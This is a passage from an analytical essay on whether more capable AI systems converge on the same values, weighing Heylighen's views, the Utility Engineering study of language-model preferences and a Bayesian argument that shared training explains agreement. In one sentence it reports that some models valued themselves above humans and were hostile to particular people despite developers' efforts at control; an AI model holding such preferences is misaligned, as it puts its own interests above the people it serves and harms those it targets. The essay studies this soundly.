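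Even if Heylighen is right, his argument doesn't show that all sufficiently rational and knowledgeable agents would converge on the same values. If knowledge and values evolve together, agents with different histories should have different combinations of the two. He says that natural selection tends to make organisms selfish and competitive, whereas developers select AI systems for satisfying their users. Both could be very intelligent without either having to adopt the other's values.

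### The preferences of language models

Researchers can now compare the stated preferences of weaker and stronger language models. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models to choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options swapped and combined the answers.

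The researchers then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the chance of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns the result into a probability by means of the bell curve. For example, if the parrot has an average utility of 1, another outcome has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. The better such numbers fit a model's actual choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

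Larger models had more coherent preferences. They were more decisive, and their preferences were less often circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. In the largest models, the figure was below 1%.

This is evidence that more capable models are more consistent, but not that they agree with each other. A model with the opposite preferences would have just as few circular preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also report that some models valued themselves above humans and were hostile to the interests of particular people, despite developers' efforts to control what the models say.

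The answers also don't show how stable these preferences would be outside the experiment. Models could not answer that they had no preference, and their answers only described what they would choose. Combining the results from the two orders can also hide a habit of choosing whichever outcome comes first, because a model that always did this would choose each outcome half the time. This could make some models look indifferent when they were only responding to the order, but it can't explain why larger models were more decisive after the orders were combined.

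Heylighen doubts that a language model's values form a single scale. He says that its answers to different prompts may imply inconsistent values, because the model responds to the whole preceding conversation and learned from authors who disagreed. The two views can be reconciled, since a model could rank outcomes consistently across hundreds of similar questions and still express other values in a long conversation with an angry user. Researchers could test this by placing the same choice in many different conversations and checking whether the model also acts on its answer when carrying out a task.

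Models seem to be good at moral reasoning. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that they show consistently high moral understanding, and argues that we therefore can't assume a superintelligence would have only a primitive grasp of morality. Heylighen cites research suggesting that models' moral reasoning improves as their general reasoning does. These findings fit the realist's argument that general ability extends to ethics, but they are much weaker evidence that more capable models care more about acting morally, for the reason Dung gives.

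### Why agreement between models proves little

If the most capable models also came to rank outcomes in much the same way, their shared training could explain it. Developers train them on many of the same human documents, then use human ratings to make them helpful, polite and unwilling to assist with crimes. Larger models may simply learn these lessons better. A defender of the strong claim could therefore hardly cite the agreement as a case of independent minds reasoning their way to the same values. Bostrom listed inheritance from humans as one way to predict a machine's motives, and such inheritance requires no moral discovery by the machine.

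A calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that reasoning leads capable models to the same values. If it is true, she thinks there is a 95% chance that they will agree. If it is false, she still thinks there is a 90% chance, because of their similar training. When she finds that they agree, the probability of the hypothesis should become

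(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21.

She has learned almost nothing from the agreement. But suppose that developers had trained the models on unrelated material and towards opposed values, so that they had only a 5% chance of agreeing if reason played no part. Finding that they agreed would then raise her confidence from 20% to about 83%.

Training can change a model's preferences without any new moral argument. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of people who deliberate on behalf of the public. The training reduced the model's political bias, and the effect carried over to situations outside the training. The researchers regard this as a promising method of control. The result also suggests that a model's values depend a good deal on the target its developers choose, and that a different group's preferences might have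 worked just as well as a target.

A better test would start with copies of one model and train them towards opposed values. The researchers would then improve each copy's reasoning, for example by training it on mathematics, without giving feedback about values. If the copies' preferences moved towards each other as their reasoning improved, that would be some evidence for convergence. But the copies would still share everything they had learned from human writing before the experiment, so the researchers would have to rule out that the later training had only weakened the opposed values and let the values they originally shared return.
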